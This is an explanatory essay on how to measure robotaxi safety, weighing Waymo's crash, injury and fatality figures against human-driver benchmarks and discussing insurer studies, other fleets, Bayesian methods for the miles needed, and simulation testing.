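Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have driven 200 miles and had one crash, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But two vehicles crashed, so the crash involvement rate is 1 per 100 miles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, its operator also records 1 crash per 100 miles. This should be compared with the human involvement rate, which it matches. Comparing it with 0.5 would make the robotaxi seem to crash twice as often as the human drivers.

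Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with human drivers' crashes per mile makes the fleet look 78% worse than it is, because crashes involve 1.78 vehicles on average. This mistake is easy to make because official summaries usually list crashes, not vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues found it in five earlier studies of self-driving cars.

They also criticize Kalra and Paddock for using deaths per mile as the benchmark instead of vehicles in fatal crashes per mile, which is a higher rate. At the 2024 rate of 1.7 such vehicles per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 177 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it does better than human drivers, rather than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

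Local rates for surface streets in 2022 shorten the distance further, to about 125 million miles in Phoenix or Los Angeles and 76 million in San Francisco, although the San Francisco rate is based on only 34 vehicles. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* has since provided local benchmarks for the 50 largest US urban areas.

The human and robotaxi crash counts must also include the same kinds of vehicles. Police records usually leave out legally parked cars and cars that nothing touched, so Waymo leaves them out of its own count too. The comparison therefore misses any crash that a robotaxi causes without touching anything.

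### Is the average driver too easy to beat?

The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average isn't enough to show that a fleet is safe, but they consider it a legitimate comparison with how people actually drive. Waymo likewise says that its benchmark measures how its cars change the status quo. This comparison is useful for a city that wants fewer crashes, but less useful for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a sober, careful friend.

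A benchmark for sober drivers requires their mileage as well as their crash counts, and nobody records how far people drive drunk or sober. Even without that mileage, we know that if impaired drivers account for 30% of crashes, excluding them can lower the average crash rate by at most 30%, because their miles are removed too. A fleet with 80% fewer crashes than average would also beat the remaining drivers, unless the excluded drivers accounted for more than 80% of crash involvements. Excluding every lapse of attention could lower the benchmark further, since lapses may play a part in a very large share of crashes.

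Waymo has compared its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road. In the simulated tests described in Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), the software did better than this model at avoiding collisions. But the comparison covers only particular emergencies, so it cannot give a crash rate per mile.

The cars can also be compared with professional drivers. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors that stopped driverless operation in 2023, took its benchmark from a University of Michigan study of 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving. Ride-hail drivers make trips similar to those of robotaxis, but 5.6 million miles is too few to reliably estimate the rate of severe crashes. At San Francisco's rate, drivers would be expected to have fewer than two crashes causing serious injury or death over that distance.

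A related objection is that robotaxis are new, and new cars are safer whoever drives them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes how the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested this with insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars, and 86% and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. These figures imply that people in newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so the age of the cars explains only a little of the difference.

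### Empty cars and the question of fault

Robotaxis often travel with nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver who could be injured. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars (48%) were empty. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with people inside. Part of the reduction in injury crashes therefore comes from cars having nobody inside rather than from better driving.

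The sample, which contains 21 crashes with a known or possible injury, gives a rough idea of how large that part is. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the others did, there would have been about 29, nearly 40% more. An 80% reduction in injury crashes would then become about 72%. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It adds that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. The airbag comparison is the better answer because empty seats do not affect it.

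Empty miles have a drawback too, because they add traffic. But if a robotaxi has 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, it would have to drive five miles for every human mile it replaced to have as many injury crashes as they do.

Most comparisons also ignore who was at fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Counting all crashes can hide how rarely a fleet causes them, because even a perfect driver gets hit. But leaving out crashes that were someone else's fault would be worse, because a robotaxi that kept braking for no reason would cause others to run into it, and the law would often blame the driver behind. A count of all crashes includes these collisions for both robotaxis and human drivers.

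### A checklist for fair comparisons

Because there are many defensible ways to make the comparison, an analyst could pick the ones that make a fleet look safer. In January 2024, researchers from universities, insurers and companies, including Waymo and Cruise, met in Washington to discuss common standards. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) presents the fifteen resulting recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE).

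They ask researchers to pose a specific question, such as whether one fleet has fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same area, and to compare the same kinds of crashes and miles in the same units. If some bias is likely to remain, researchers should show how the result changes under other assumptions, or choose assumptions that understate the fleet's safety. Researchers should also be cautious about drawing conclusions about severe crashes from minor ones, because the two often have different causes.

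The checklist does not specify which benchmark to use, and some of its authors work for companies whose cars it would help to judge. Outsiders therefore need the data to try other benchmarks. Waymo publishes human crash counts, human mileage and its own mileage for each cell of its map, so anyone can recalculate its weighted benchmarks.

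## What have driverless miles shown so far about injuries and deaths?

Over 271.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers. They also had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. Waymo calculated these reductions itself, from crashes up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026) covers the latest Waymo update, which includes these figures.

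Waymo reports each reduction as a percentage and as a number of crashes avoided. The counts below are calculated from those two figures, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Worst outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Crashes of Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
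| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The interval for serious crashes is wide because there were only three, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. The exact 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing both ends by the 58 crashes expected of human drivers puts the fleet's rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but it could easily shift the estimated 95% reduction by several percentage points.

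The count of three may also be slightly too low. A Waymo crash counts as serious only if the company told NHTSA that someone was seriously hurt or killed and the police report agrees, whereas a human crash needs only the police report. Waymo's count therefore misses any crash that the company reported as moderate but the police recorded as serious, and any whose police report Waymo has not yet obtained. If the count missed three crashes for these reasons, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%.

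Newer crashes may also lower the figure. Waymo has reported at least four serious crashes to NHTSA since the start of June 2026, and The Machine Record describes four. In June, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo car stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, according to *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a July crash in Los Angeles, in which a driver hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo car. In a September report from Los Angeles, an SUV drove across three lanes of traffic into a Waymo car. In October, a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a stationary Waymo car.

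Adding these four crashes and a death in Dallas in August would bring the total to eight by the end of October. If the fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, human drivers would have had roughly 73 over the same distance, so the reduction would be about 89%. This estimate is rough because the police may not have recorded all of these injuries as serious, and other crashes may be missing from the count.

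### How the record grew

The first study in the series, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all Waymo researchers, covered 7.14 million driverless miles up to October 2023. Teoh and colleagues summarize the result as a crash rate 55% below that of human drivers. At today's benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only one or two serious crashes over that distance, so the distance was far too short to measure the rate of serious crashes.

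A peer-reviewed paper summarized by Boing Boing (2025) reported an 85% reduction in serious crashes over Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek (2025) reported a 91% reduction at nearly 100 million miles in mid-2025. Waymo put the reduction at 92% at the end of that year, after 170.7 million miles. Waymo (2026) then reported 94% at just over 220 million miles in March.

The percentage rose because the fleet drove another three months without adding a serious crash, which does not mean that the cars were getting steadily safer. The March figures imply 3 serious crashes against 50 expected, and the June figures imply 3 against 58. The reduction in injury crashes is a better guide to the trend because it is based on more crashes. It has been 82% in each of the last three updates, while total mileage grew by 59%.

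NHTSA changed its crash reporting thresholds in June 2025. No human benchmark follows the new rules, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its crashes involving any property damage or injury, however minor, with those of human drivers. The new rules should not affect the counts of injuries and airbag deployments, which companies must still report.

The injury reduction varies between cities, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of this variation comes from differences in human drivers' crash rates. Waymo's cars had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in each of the five areas, while the human benchmark ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

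### The crashes that remain

Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of injury crash much better than others. They had 15 at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. They had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72, and 7 involving pedestrians instead of 93. Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88, and make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes.

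In most robotaxi collisions, another driver runs into the robotaxi. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, though the confidence interval for that reduction barely includes zero.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In 24 more, another vehicle or a cyclist hit it from some other direction. The Waymo car touched nothing in two crashes, and responsibility was mixed or unclear in the remaining four. Only one of the 78 crashes involved a moving Waymo car hitting someone in circumstances that might make it partly responsible. The car struck a child near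 a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour. The review relies on Waymo's own accounts of the crashes, although police, witnesses and other drivers can contradict them.

One of the two crashes without contact happened in October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not yet qualified for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The crash rates Waymo compares include only crashes on surface streets in which something touched its car, so they exclude this one on both grounds.

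### Checks by insurers

Two checks on Waymo's figures come from the insurance industry. In one, a study for the insurer-funded IIHS, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than the human rate, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate (interval 68% to 89%), based on 14 Waymo crashes. That count excludes seven crashes in which the severity of any injury was unknown. Including such crashes for both Waymo and human drivers would lower the reduction to 75%.

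The agreement with Waymo's 82% is reassuring because the two methods count injury crashes so differently. Waymo includes every alleged injury and raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. This gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues exclude complaints too slight for a police report and don't adjust the human rate, which gives 0.28 and 1.49. Both rates are less than half of Waymo's estimates, but the ratio between them is almost the same.

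The IIHS team is independent of Waymo, but it relied on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. Hiding a crash would be risky for Waymo, since NHTSA can impose penalties and the other people involved can complain. Outsiders would have a harder time noticing an error in the mileage.

Insurance claims depend less than crash counts on what the company tells the regulator, because the other party makes the claim. They also give some indication of who was responsible, which crash counts don't. In their first study, over 3.8 million miles, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. Their second study, over 25.3 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims. Some injury claims were to be expected over the longer distance.

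Waymo co-wrote this study, NBC Bay Area reported, so it is not independent either. The number of claims also depends on how readily people seek compensation, not just on how well someone drives. People may be quicker to claim against a wealthy company than against another driver, which would make Waymo look worse than it is. It is therefore hard to attribute the large reduction to differences in how people make claims.

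### The deaths so far

At least three fatal crashes have involved Waymo's driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues found none in the reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, so all three happened after that period.

NBC Bay Area described a crash in San Francisco on January 19, 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. A Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several vehicles stopped at a junction, including an empty Waymo car waiting at a red light, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. The crash killed a 27-year-old man, and police arrested the Tesla's driver. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but its miles were not driverless because an operator was behind the wheel.

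The second was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot, according to Understanding AI. The impact threw the motorcyclist into the path of another car, and the motorcyclist died in hospital.

The third happened in Dallas in August 2026. A driver hit a man crossing the street outside a crosswalk, and the impact pushed him into an oncoming Waymo car, according to the police account in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the Waymo car was empty and had slowed down.

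In all three crashes, a person driving or riding another vehicle caused the first impact. The San Francisco car was standing still and could have done almost nothing to change the outcome. The other two were moving, and a car's position and speed can affect how a crash ends even if the car did not start it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either Waymo car drove badly.

All three still count in a fair comparison, because the human benchmark also includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

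### Is the death rate lower than the human one?

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths. The IIHS data allow a rough test of this. Human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Over 271.3 million miles, that rate would give 5.98 involvements on average. The Poisson model then gives the chance that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would do as well as Waymo's:

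| Fatal crashes up to June 2026 | Chance of that many or fewer at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 15% |

Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by the end of June, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe. Their estimated rate of fatal crashes is 67% below the human rate, but the 95% interval runs from 96% below to 21% above, so the difference narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. It would have been significant if there had been one fatal crash or none.

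However, these figures are not weighted to Waymo's mix of cities, and weighting them could change the result. Two fatal crashes would be significantly fewer than expected if the expected number for human drivers were at least 6.3, slightly above the 5.98 used here. About 30% of Waymo's miles are in the San Francisco Bay Area, compared with 12% of the human miles in the IIHS data. The 2022 county rates for surface streets, which are higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, would put the expected number at about 7.7. The chance of two or fewer fatal crashes would then be 1.7%, making the result statistically significant.

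That result is also fragile, because the San Francisco rate comes from only 34 vehicles in fatal crashes and some of Waymo's Bay Area miles are outside the county. A single additional death or a modest change in the benchmark could change the test's result. The evidence therefore suggests a lower death rate but does not establish one.

The result also depends on whether one counts vehicles or deaths. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, 3.0 deaths would be expected if humans had driven Waymo's distance. Two deaths would then be unremarkable, since the chance of two or fewer would be 42%. But Scanlon and colleagues criticize this kind of comparison because it sets a fleet's fatal crashes against deaths per mile.

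Critics of Waymo also use death rates. The Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group, called an episode of its podcast *Waymo is 5.5 times worse than a human driver* (2026). The episode's notes refer listeners to the IIHS's driver death rates by make and model, which measure how often drivers die in a given car. All three people killed in Waymo's crashes were outside its cars, so those rates would not be a suitable comparison. A ratio of 5.5 would also be very hard to reconcile with the IIHS data on fatal crashes, which imply that human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance.

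More miles should give a clearer answer fairly soon. If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes is two-thirds below the rate in the IIHS data, a test that allows up to four fatal crashes over about 415 million miles would have an 81% chance of detecting the difference. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance in about March 2027. Ideally, someone would set the benchmark and the distance before looking at any more results.

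### Do fewer injuries mean fewer deaths?

The reduction in injuries gives good reason to expect a reduction in deaths, because fatal and non-fatal crashes share many causes, such as speeding, drinking and distraction. Waymo points out that its cars are designed to follow the speed limit, can't be drunk or distracted, and require passengers to wear seat belts.

It is hard to know how many deaths Waymo's cars should prevent. If fatal crashes had fallen by 82%, like injury crashes, we would expect the cars to have had about 1.1 by June 2026, with a 29% chance of two or more, so two would not be surprising. If fatal crashes had fallen by 95%, like serious crashes, we would expect only 0.3, with about a 4% chance of two or more. So far, the record fits the smaller reduction better.

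The same pattern appears within the three serious crashes. Waymo's count includes any crash in which the police recorded a death, so the San Francisco and Tempe crashes are presumably two of the three. The third may be a 2023 San Francisco crash described in The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light*. The fleeing car hit a Waymo car and then pedestrians on the sidewalk, one of whom suffered major injuries. If this is right, two-thirds of Waymo's crashes involving serious injury or death were fatal, compared with about a tenth for human drivers (6 expected fatal crashes among the 58).

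Three crashes are far too few to establish a different ratio, but there is a plausible reason for one. Software can avoid its own mistakes and many of other people's, but it can do little to protect a car stopped at a red light from another approaching at 95 miles per hour. The crashes that a good driver cannot avoid may be unusually violent. If so, deaths would fall by less than serious injuries, and some deaths would continue as long as robotaxis share the road with reckless drivers.

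More worryingly, software may have dangerous faults that human drivers don't. The human ratio of deaths to injuries comes from the mistakes people make. A program might handle almost every situation well but fail to recognize one unusual obstacle at full speed. That fault could kill someone without first causing the dozens of minor injuries that would give a warning. Waymo allows for a changed ratio in its statistics by grouping deaths with serious injuries, because a technology that caused mostly fatal crashes would look too safe if researchers counted only the non-fatal ones.

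The road miles put only a loose limit on how often such a fault could cause fatal crashes. In 271.3 million miles, no known fatal crash began with a Waymo car hitting someone. By the rule of three, the rate of such crashes is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. That limit is half the rate at which human drivers are involved in fatal crashes of any kind. A rare fault that caused fatal crashes at a quarter of that human rate would still have a 22% chance of causing none in 271.3 million miles.

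The injury record therefore makes a lower death rate likely, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much lower. The death rate is likely to be lower mainly because driverless cars that cause so few injuries would probably not kill as many people as human drivers do.

### What is known of other fleets

None of this evidence applies to other companies. Waymo is still the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*.

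Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, had 10 crashes in the IIHS study that were or may have been police-reportable. Its crash rate was about two and a half times the human benchmark if its cars drove 1 million miles during the study period, but 75% below the benchmark if they drove 10 million. The Center for Auto Safety's podcast notes report 123 Zoox collisions in autonomous mode by August 2026, but we can't judge from that count whether the cars are safe or dangerous without knowing how many miles they drove. Understanding AI found five Zoox crashes with injuries between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, some of them with a test driver on board.

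Tesla reported two crashes with injuries in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. But Tesla withholds almost all the important details of its reports, including the account of what happened, and its record mixes driverless miles with supervised ones. Even if all its miles had been driverless, a million of them without an injury crash would show only that the rate was below about 3 per million miles, compared with the 3.77 that Waymo uses as its benchmark for human drivers.

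The IIHS study included 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were or may have been police-reportable, 38 of them in 2023. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's car was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of the 41, compared with 16% of Waymo's 64. That gap amounts to only a few crashes. Cruise stopped running driverless cars in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise's cars may have crashed more often than Waymo's, but the study lacked the mileage data to check.

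Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, has the world's second large driverless record. It said in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, enough to measure injury rates quite precisely. But outsiders can learn almost nothing about safety from those miles, because the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove posts by the public about self-driving cars crashing or having problems.

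In the United States, operators could easily supply the missing mileage figures, since they all know how far their cars drive. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, with separate figures for supervised and driverless miles. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

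## Can other evidence reduce the miles needed?

The requirement of 275 million miles without a death is the same however much engineers have already tested the car. In practice, an assessor knows something about a car before it first drives without a person at the wheel. Counting that knowledge can cut the requirement to about a quarter, but only if the assessor is already fairly sure that the car is much safer than human drivers, and only as long as nobody dies.

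### Starting from a partial belief

Bayesian inference combines earlier knowledge with new data. The assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and updates those probabilities as the vehicles accumulate miles. But a complete prior requires more detail than anyone has. An assessor may have reason to be 90% sure that the death rate is below some figure, but no reason to spread the other 10% over the higher rates in any particular way. With few or no deaths, there is too little data to outweigh an arbitrary choice.

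Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify only part of a prior. Zhao and colleagues adapted it to self-driving cars in 2019, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) developed it further. The assessor chooses an engineering goal ε for the death rate and states the probability θ that the cars meet it. The assessor also sets a lower limit on the rate, because a tyre can burst even on a car with perfect software. Many complete priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim under test.

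Both papers prove that this worst prior contains only two death rates. Suppose the claim is that the rate is below p, which is higher than ε, and the fleet has driven n miles without a death. The worst prior gives probability θ to a rate of ε and 1 − θ to a rate of p. Among cars that meet the goal, those that only just meet it are the least likely to have a clean record. Among cars that are too dangerous, those that are only just too dangerous are the most likely to have one. The lowest possible confidence in the claim is therefore

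C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

For rates this small, the number of miles needed is very nearly

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

In the papers' example, the goal is a death rate one-hundredth of the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that they are safer than human drivers, while one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million.

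A less ambitious goal gives a similar answer. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the cars cause at most 1 death per billion miles, which is odds of 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. Over 75 million miles, a fleet that just meets the goal has a 93% chance of causing no deaths, and a fleet with the human death rate has a 44% chance. The first chance is 2.1 times the second, so 75 million miles without a death are enough to reach 95% confidence.

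The answer changes quickly with the prior confidence:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 death per billion miles | Deathless miles needed for 95% confidence that it is below the human rate |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 75 million |
| 80% | 157 million |
| 50% | 297 million |
| 10% | 519 million |

If prior confidence is 90%, the miles only have to reduce the remaining doubt from 10% to 5%. If it is below about 56%, this method requires more miles than the 275 million needed without a prior.

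The two requirements also don't mean quite the same thing. Kalra and Paddock's 95% means that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would fail the test 95% of the time. The Bayesian 95% is the probability that the cars are safer than human drivers, given what the assessor believed at the start. Someone who doesn't share that belief need not accept the result.

The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the engineering goal. If an assessor's only stated belief concerns a rate of 1 death per billion miles, no amount of driving by the fleet will make them confident of a lower rate.

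### What a single death does

The lower limit on the death rate has no effect on these results while nobody has died, but it is essential after the first death. Without it, the worst prior could have the whole 90% at a death rate of zero. A death is impossible at that rate, so the first one would reduce the assessor's guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of further driving would restore it.

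Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper sets the limit at 1 death per quadrillion miles, a distance Americans collectively drive in about 300 years. With this limit, a single death in the example above raises the requirement from 75 million miles to about 1.6 billion. If the assessor could justify a limit of 1 death per 10 billion miles, the requirement would be about 500 million miles. Both figures exceed the 435 million miles that the exact test needs with one death and no prior. The excess grows with more deaths. Showing a rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths takes 79 billion miles with the paper's method, compared with 5 billion in the RAND study.

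The higher limit is easier to defend when the count includes every death, since people will sometimes crash into a robotaxi that is standing still. But even this limit doesn't help Waymo much. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles and been in crashes that killed two people. For an assessor who began 90% sure of the billion-mile goal, the method would now guarantee only about 1% confidence that the death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. That figure is a worst case rather than an estimate, so it doesn't suggest that the cars are as deadly as human drivers. But Waymo can no longer use this method to reduce the miles it needs, unless it counts only deaths that its cars' own driving caused. The human benchmark would then have to leave out deaths that other people caused.

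The kind of failure can matter as much as the number of failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor, a program that checks the main driving software and either allows its plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They compare an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred with one who knows only that the monitor failed.

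Until the monitor fails, both assessors need the same amount of evidence. After one failure, the better-informed assessor can need up to a thousand times as many further correct decisions as the other to regain 95% confidence. If that assessor sets a lower limit only on the total failure rate, and not on each kind of failure, no number of correct decisions is enough. This is because the assessor's starting beliefs allowed for a good monitor that almost never fails in one particular way, so seeing that failure is strong evidence against the monitor being good. An assessor who knows only the number of failures misses this and ends up too confident, despite using a cautious method. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failures that could have produced the count and accepting the lowest result.

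Their numbers are illustrative and concern a monitor's decisions, which nobody has yet converted into crashes per mile. The problem still applies directly to public crash data, because companies may ask NHTSA to keep the description of each crash confidential. An outsider who has only the number of crashes could be too optimistic without knowing it.

### What could justify 90% confidence?

In principle, if engineers had checked many similar systems in the same way, the assessor could base the prior on the share that later proved safe. But only a handful of driverless fleets exist, and few have driven far enough to provide useful evidence about death rates.

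Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about safety monitors that don't depend on machine learning. A program that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle ahead is much simpler than one that drives through a city, so engineers can check it by conventional methods. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) think this could work for a heavy truck in a mine. They don't expect it to work for cars on public roads, where dangerous situations can be hard to recognize and an overcautious monitor would make the car too slow to be useful. How well a monitor works also depends on the car it protects, so a good record in one car doesn't carry over to another.

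Experts have been badly wrong about expensive, carefully checked systems. Bishop and colleagues cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Their later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima.

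Even a 10% chance of being wrong about a system's safety can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) imagines a system that has a 90% chance of being so reliable that it fails once in 10 million missions, and a 10% chance of being one that fails once in 100. The overall probability of failure on the next mission is about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the second possibility. An assessor who is 90% sure that a car is safe therefore also needs to consider how dangerous it would be if it is not.

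The 2019 paper described the problem of supporting strong enough priors as unsolved, and Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues still considered it open in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025). The 90% in these examples is an assumption made to illustrate the method, and nobody has derived it from evidence about a real fleet.

### Simulation and scenario tests

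By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation, compared with about 20 million on roads. If simulated miles were as good as real ones, that would nearly have reached the 11 billion miles RAND estimated were needed to demonstrate a 20% reduction in deaths.

Most miles are uneventful, so companies also test particular scenarios, such as a car cutting in at speed or a child running out from behind a van. They can run these tests in a simulator or on a closed track. To get from test results to a crash rate, an assessor has to know how often each scenario occurs in real driving. If scenario type i makes up a share wᵢ of the situations a car meets, and the car fails in a share fᵢ of them, its overall probability of failure per situation is

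f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Scenario tests estimate how often a car crashes in each scenario (the f's), but how often it meets each scenario (the w's) has to come from road data. Suppose a car crashes in 1 of every 1,000 simulated cut-ins. With that same test result, it would have one such crash every million miles if it met such a cut-in every 1,000 miles, but only one every 10 million miles if it met one every 10,000 miles.

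The sum also has to include every scenario that matters, and nobody can list them all. Zhao and colleagues object that scenario testing therefore has no sound rule for when to stop. Companies can measure how many of their chosen combinations of speed, weather and road layout they have covered, but they have to decide arbitrarily how finely to divide speed or rainfall. Even covering every combination doesn't reveal the residual risk, the crash rate that remains after testing.

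According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the international standard ISO 21448 has a rule for when road testing can stop. The rule uses the same formula as the 275-million-mile calculation, but with an acceptable rate in place of the human drivers' rate. The test drives must also cover the relevant hazardous scenarios, including unknown ones.

Scenario tests are better suited to finding faults than to estimating how often the car will crash, but finding more faults doesn't always make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. Fixing dozens of those may do less good than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years. Ordinary driving tends to reveal the common faults first.

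Zhao and colleagues compare scenario testing with random driving for finding a single fault that affects only one of n scenario types. If testers divide their tests equally among the types, scenario testing is more likely to find the fault when the affected type makes up much less than 1/n of real driving, and random driving is more likely to find it when that type makes up much more.

To test whether a simulator is realistic, Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates in matched real and simulated scenarios. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require at least 95% confidence that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other. The data give only about 83%, so the simulator fails the test.

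A simulator's near-miss rate can be checked against real driving because near misses are common. Deaths are so rare that a limited sample of real driving will almost always contain none, so a simulator that also produces none could match the sample and still be badly wrong about the death rate. Simulation can therefore make a low death rate more plausible, but it can't replace the miles needed to measure one.

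### Replaying fatal crashes

One kind of simulation deals with deaths directly by replaying fatal crashes. For *Replaying real life* (2021), Waymo collected every fatal crash from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where it ran its robotaxi service. It left out crashes that its cars would not have faced, such as those outside their operating domain, then reconstructed the rest and simulated what would have happened with its software in place of a human driver.

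According to 9to5Google, the software replaced the driver who had started the crash in 52 of the simulations, and it avoided the crash every time. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reports that the software prevented 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver, who had to respond to the first driver's mistake.

Waymo's Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues have since simulated both the software and their model of an attentive human driver in reconstructed fatal collisions (*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, 2026). In 16 conflicts, the software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the model driver removed 84%. The software therefore left less than half as much risk as the model driver, although 16 conflicts is a small sample.

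These results are good evidence that the cars would avoid many of the mistakes that kill people now. The road record also supports this, especially at intersections. But every crash in the Chandler study began with a human driver, so the study can't reveal mistakes that only software would make. A car that eliminated speeding and drunk driving would do very well in these simulations even if it sometimes failed to detect an overturned truck. Waymo also ran the simulations itself and had to assume how other people would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

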